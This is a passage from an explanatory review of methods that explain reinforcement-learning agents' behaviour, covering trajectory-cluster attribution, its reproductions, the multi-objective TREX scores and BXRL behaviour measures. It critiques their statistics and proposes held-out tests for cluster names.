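| 2 | 1.00 | 92.3% | 66.7 | 4.0% |

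Agents retrained without one of the clusters chose the same action as the original agent only 6 to 10 per cent of the time. That is barely more than chance, since two agents choosing at random among the 18 actions in *Seaquest* would agree about 5.6 per cent of the time. Almost any change to the training data would probably have altered most of the actions, whatever behaviour the removed cluster contained.

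When nearly every removal changes the action, the tie-break decides most attributions. The table fits this explanation, since the share of attributions falls almost steadily as the change in the data summary grows. Clusters 5 and 7 together received 57 per cent of the attributions, although the agents trained without them had slightly higher estimated values than the original. (Deshmukh and colleagues write that no reduced dataset did better than the full one, but their table contradicts this.) Removing cluster 3 reduced the estimated value almost to zero, yet that cluster received only 3 per cent of the attributions.

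A control would show whether removing a cluster changes the agent's actions because of the behaviour in that cluster. For each cluster, a researcher could remove as many randomly chosen segments as it contains, retrain the agent and repeat this several times. If random removals also changed nine actions in ten, the effect of removing a cluster could not be attributed to the behaviour in it. Deshmukh and colleagues did not report this comparison with these results, so the *Seaquest* attributions are poor evidence about causes. The grid-world attributions are more credible because the changes there were selective.

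### Do people agree with the attributions?

Deshmukh and colleagues also ran a study with ten people who fully understood the grid world. Participants saw an action by the agent and a few trajectories. Some of these came from the attribution method, one was random, and one came from a different cluster. In one task, participants chose the trajectory that best explained the action, and they picked one of the method's trajectories 70 per cent of the time, averaged over three rounds.

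In the other task, participants marked every trajectory they thought relevant. On average, nine of the ten marked one of the method's two trajectories, but they considered the other about as relevant as a random one.

With ten people and three rounds, 70 per cent is 21 choices out of 30. Even if all the choices were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 52 to 83 per cent. If two of the four options came from the method, as in the second task, guessing would give 50 per cent, which is only slightly below the lower end of the interval.

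The design would be flawed even with a larger sample, because it compares people's intuitions with the method's output and treats the output as correct. When the two disagree, either could be wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the 70 per cent as good alignment and the remaining 30 per cent as a sign that people need such tools, so almost any result would have supported the method. They also never asked participants to predict the agent's next action, with or without the attributions, so the study doesn't show that the explanations improved anyone's understanding.

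Two teams tried to reproduce the work in 2024. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, had the original code for the grid world only and rebuilt the other experiments themselves. They tested four claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | Partly holds |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a high-level pattern | Partly holds |
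| Trajectories far from the current state influence the decision | Partly holds |
| People correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision | Not supported |

The first claim is weak because most of the estimated values differ very little. In the original grid-world results, the agent trained on all the data had an estimated value of 0.3061, and removing a cluster lowered this by 0.0015 or less in eight of ten cases. These drops are in the predicted direction but far too small to show that the removed cluster contained an important behaviour.

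The second claim matters most for understanding, because a cluster can't be meaningfully named if its trajectories share no pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined the clusters from 250 grid-world trajectories as well as the original 60, and from DBSCAN as well as X-means. They also checked names by applying a rule to every trajectory in a cluster, whereas the original work had mostly shown examples. Dataset size is worth varying because sixty trajectories in ten clusters average only six per cluster, so two or three unusual episodes can change the pattern a cluster seems to show.

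They tested the fourth claim in their own study with 20 people. They concluded that they could not support the claim, in part because the original experiment was so limited.

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive about the method in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They rebuilt the *Seaquest* and HalfCheetah experiments, tried another way of clustering, ranked the trajectories within each cluster, and found that the method worked. But their human study suggested that people found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. This is a serious drawback, since people can usually understand an agent in a small grid world just by watching it.

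People's preference for Rishav and colleagues' segment-based explanations is plausible, because a short clip is easier to take in than a full episode. But people can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict what the agent will do. Asking the same participants to predict actions in new episodes would test whether the explanations they prefer also help with prediction.

### Agents with two objectives

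*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts the retraining idea to agents that pursue two objectives at once, to find out which of an agent's behaviours favour which objective. Its HalfCheetah, for example, has to run fast and save energy. The user sets weights for the two objectives, such as 0.5 and 0.5, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

For each set of weights, they recorded 25 episodes of up to 500 steps and cut them into segments of 20 steps, with an overlap of 5. They grouped the segments using K-means, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette, and got between three and six. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the agent from all the recordings, and further models with one cluster left out. With equal weights, the HalfCheetah models earned these returns:

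| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The robot ran faster and saved less energy without cluster 0, and ran slower and saved more energy without cluster 2. The recordings show small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in cluster 2, as one would expect if the clusters had these effects.

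The team scores each cluster by how far its removal shifts the balance between the objectives. Let $\Delta R^i$ be the share of the return on objective $i$ that the model loses without the cluster, and $w_i$ the weight of that objective. The score is then

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \lvert w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2 \rvert.$$

The printed formula uses $\Delta R^1$ twice, which must be a misprint. For cluster 0, the changes are −0.340 and 0.148, so the score should be 0.244. The published score is 0.488, which leaves out the weights. The scores for the Swimmer, a jointed robot that moves through fluid, include the weights, so comparing 0.488 with the Swimmer's highest score of 0.363 would wrongly suggest that the HalfCheetah cluster mattered more.

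An important behaviour can still get a low score. The four-legged Ant has to travel along two axes, and in one of its clusters it moves quickly along the diagonal. Removing that cluster cut both returns by 13 to 14 per cent, but the two losses almost cancelled out, so the score was only 0.004.

The retrained models are also imperfect copies, which limits what can be learned from removing clusters. With weights of 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for energy saving, the original Swimmer agent scored 51.3 for speed, while the model trained on all its recordings scored 69.8, about 18 points more. Removing any one of the six clusters changed that model's score by 4 to 19 points. The largest changes were about as big as this copying error, and without repeated training runs it is impossible to tell whether removing the clusters caused them. The HalfCheetah results with equal weights are stronger, because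 one removal raised the speed score by more than 500 points and another lowered it by more than 500, while the copying error was about 190 points.

### Names based on a few examples

Rajapakse and colleagues interpreted their clusters by watching the segments nearest each centre. These segments are the most typical by the chosen distance measure, so watching them reveals little about the rest of the cluster. In one Ant cluster, for instance, the central segments show a robot that doesn't move. But the team's plot of that cluster has at least two separate clumps of points, and they acknowledge that the cluster may contain several less frequent behaviours, so "immobile" may describe only part of it.

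People can also find a convincing story for almost any result. Removing HalfCheetah's cluster 0 made the robot faster, according to the returns, and *TREX* describes the cluster's behaviour as opposing speed in its results section. Its discussion section reports the opposite result and concludes that the cluster was responsible for speed. Both explanations sound plausible to a reader who hasn't checked the returns.

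A few examples can easily mislead an analyst about what a cluster represents. Suppose the robot brakes in half the segments in a cluster. An analyst who watches three random segments has a 12.5 per cent chance of seeing it brake in all three. With ten such clusters, the chance of this happening in at least one is 74 per cent. The true risk is higher, because the analyst usually names the cluster after watching and would have noticed turning, jumping or stopping just as readily.

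The remedy is to treat the name as a prediction about segments that nobody has yet examined:

1. Before clustering, set aside some complete episodes. Overlapping segments from one episode share steps, so splitting an episode between the two sets would make the test too easy.
2. Name each cluster from the other episodes, and write the name as a rule that someone else could apply, such as "the submarine rises to the surface and refills its oxygen".
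3. Assign the new segments to clusters using the existing centres.
4. Draw random segments from inside and outside the cluster, and ask people who don't know which is which whether the rule fits. A program can do this if the rule is precise enough.

The test needs segments from outside the cluster, because a name can fit nearly all of a cluster's members and also fit many segments elsewhere. Suppose a cluster named "surfacing" holds 200 of 1,000 new segments, and the rule fits 45 of 50 segments drawn from the cluster and 5 of 50 drawn from elsewhere. The rule then fits about 90 per cent of the cluster (with a 95 per cent interval of 79 to 96 per cent), or 180 segments, and about 10 per cent of the other 800, or 80 segments. Nearly a third of the surfacing therefore happens outside the cluster, and anyone who used the cluster to count how often the submarine surfaces would get too low a number.

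Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied their rule to every member of a cluster, which avoids selective examples. Testing the rule on new trajectories as well would show whether the pattern holds beyond the original dataset. Neither check shows that the grouping is the only reasonable one, since the same data can support several.

### Behaviours defined in advance

An analyst who already knows which behaviour matters doesn't need to discover it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour as a measure $m$, a function that takes a policy and returns a number. The higher the number, the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. Their practical examples all average some property of the policy over a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of observations:

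$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right].$$

For a warehouse robot that drives too fast towards people, $\mathcal{D}$ could contain recorded situations where it approaches someone, and $g$ could be the probability that the robot speeds up. If that probability averages 0.2, then $m = 0.2$.

Some faults appear only in a pattern of many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so explaining any single recommendation would reveal nothing wrong. The fault is how often the song is played, which a measure can express directly.

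A measure also separates what the agent tends to do from how often it has the chance. Suppose the warehouse robot speeds up in 20 per cent of its encounters with people. It would speed up 10 times in a week with 50 encounters and 40 times in a week with 200. A cluster of "speeding towards people" segments would grow fourfold, although the policy hadn't changed. The measure would stay at 0.2, because its collection of situations is fixed. For the same reason, engineers can compare $m$ before and after an update, whereas clustering the new recordings might move the boundaries of every group.

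If $m$ changes smoothly with the policy's parameters $\theta$, an analyst can also ask which training records made the behaviour stronger. A training step on record $i$ with loss $L_i$ and step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L_i$, so the measure changes by about

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\, \nabla m \cdot \nabla L_i.$$

Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $\nabla m = (2, -1)$ and $\nabla L_i = (-0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so a training step on the record with step size 0.01 raises $m$ by about 0.02. This estimate takes much less compute than retraining an agent without each cluster. But it approximates the effect of only one step, and later training may reverse that effect.

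Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods, including this kind of data attribution, could explain a chosen measure, but they did not implement any of them for this purpose. They released a driving simulator, HighJax, in which others can define and test behaviours. They don't say what form an explanation should take, but suggest comparing different forms through user studies with objective measures of success.

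The choice of situations limits what a measure can detect. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only encounters in wide aisles, $m$ does not measure behaviour in narrow ones. A robot could also have a high $m$ but never speed towards anyone in practice, because it always takes routes that avoid people. Recordings would show that the behaviour never occurs.

Above all, someone has to think of the behaviour before measuring it. Rachum and colleagues contrast their approach with Rishav and colleagues' method, which finds behaviours automatically but doesn't let the user pick one to explain. Automatic discovery is more useful when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. For example, the catalogues that Lu and colleagues' AI agents compiled included patterns missing from the lists people had drawn up.

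An analyst can use both approaches in turn. If clustering the warehouse recordings revealed an unexpected group of segments in which the robot speeds towards people, the analyst could test that description on new episodes and then write it as a measure. To check whether the next version of the robot still had the fault, the analyst would only need to have it act on the same recorded situations, without clustering again. If $m$ fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the new version would be speeding up a tenth as often in those situations.
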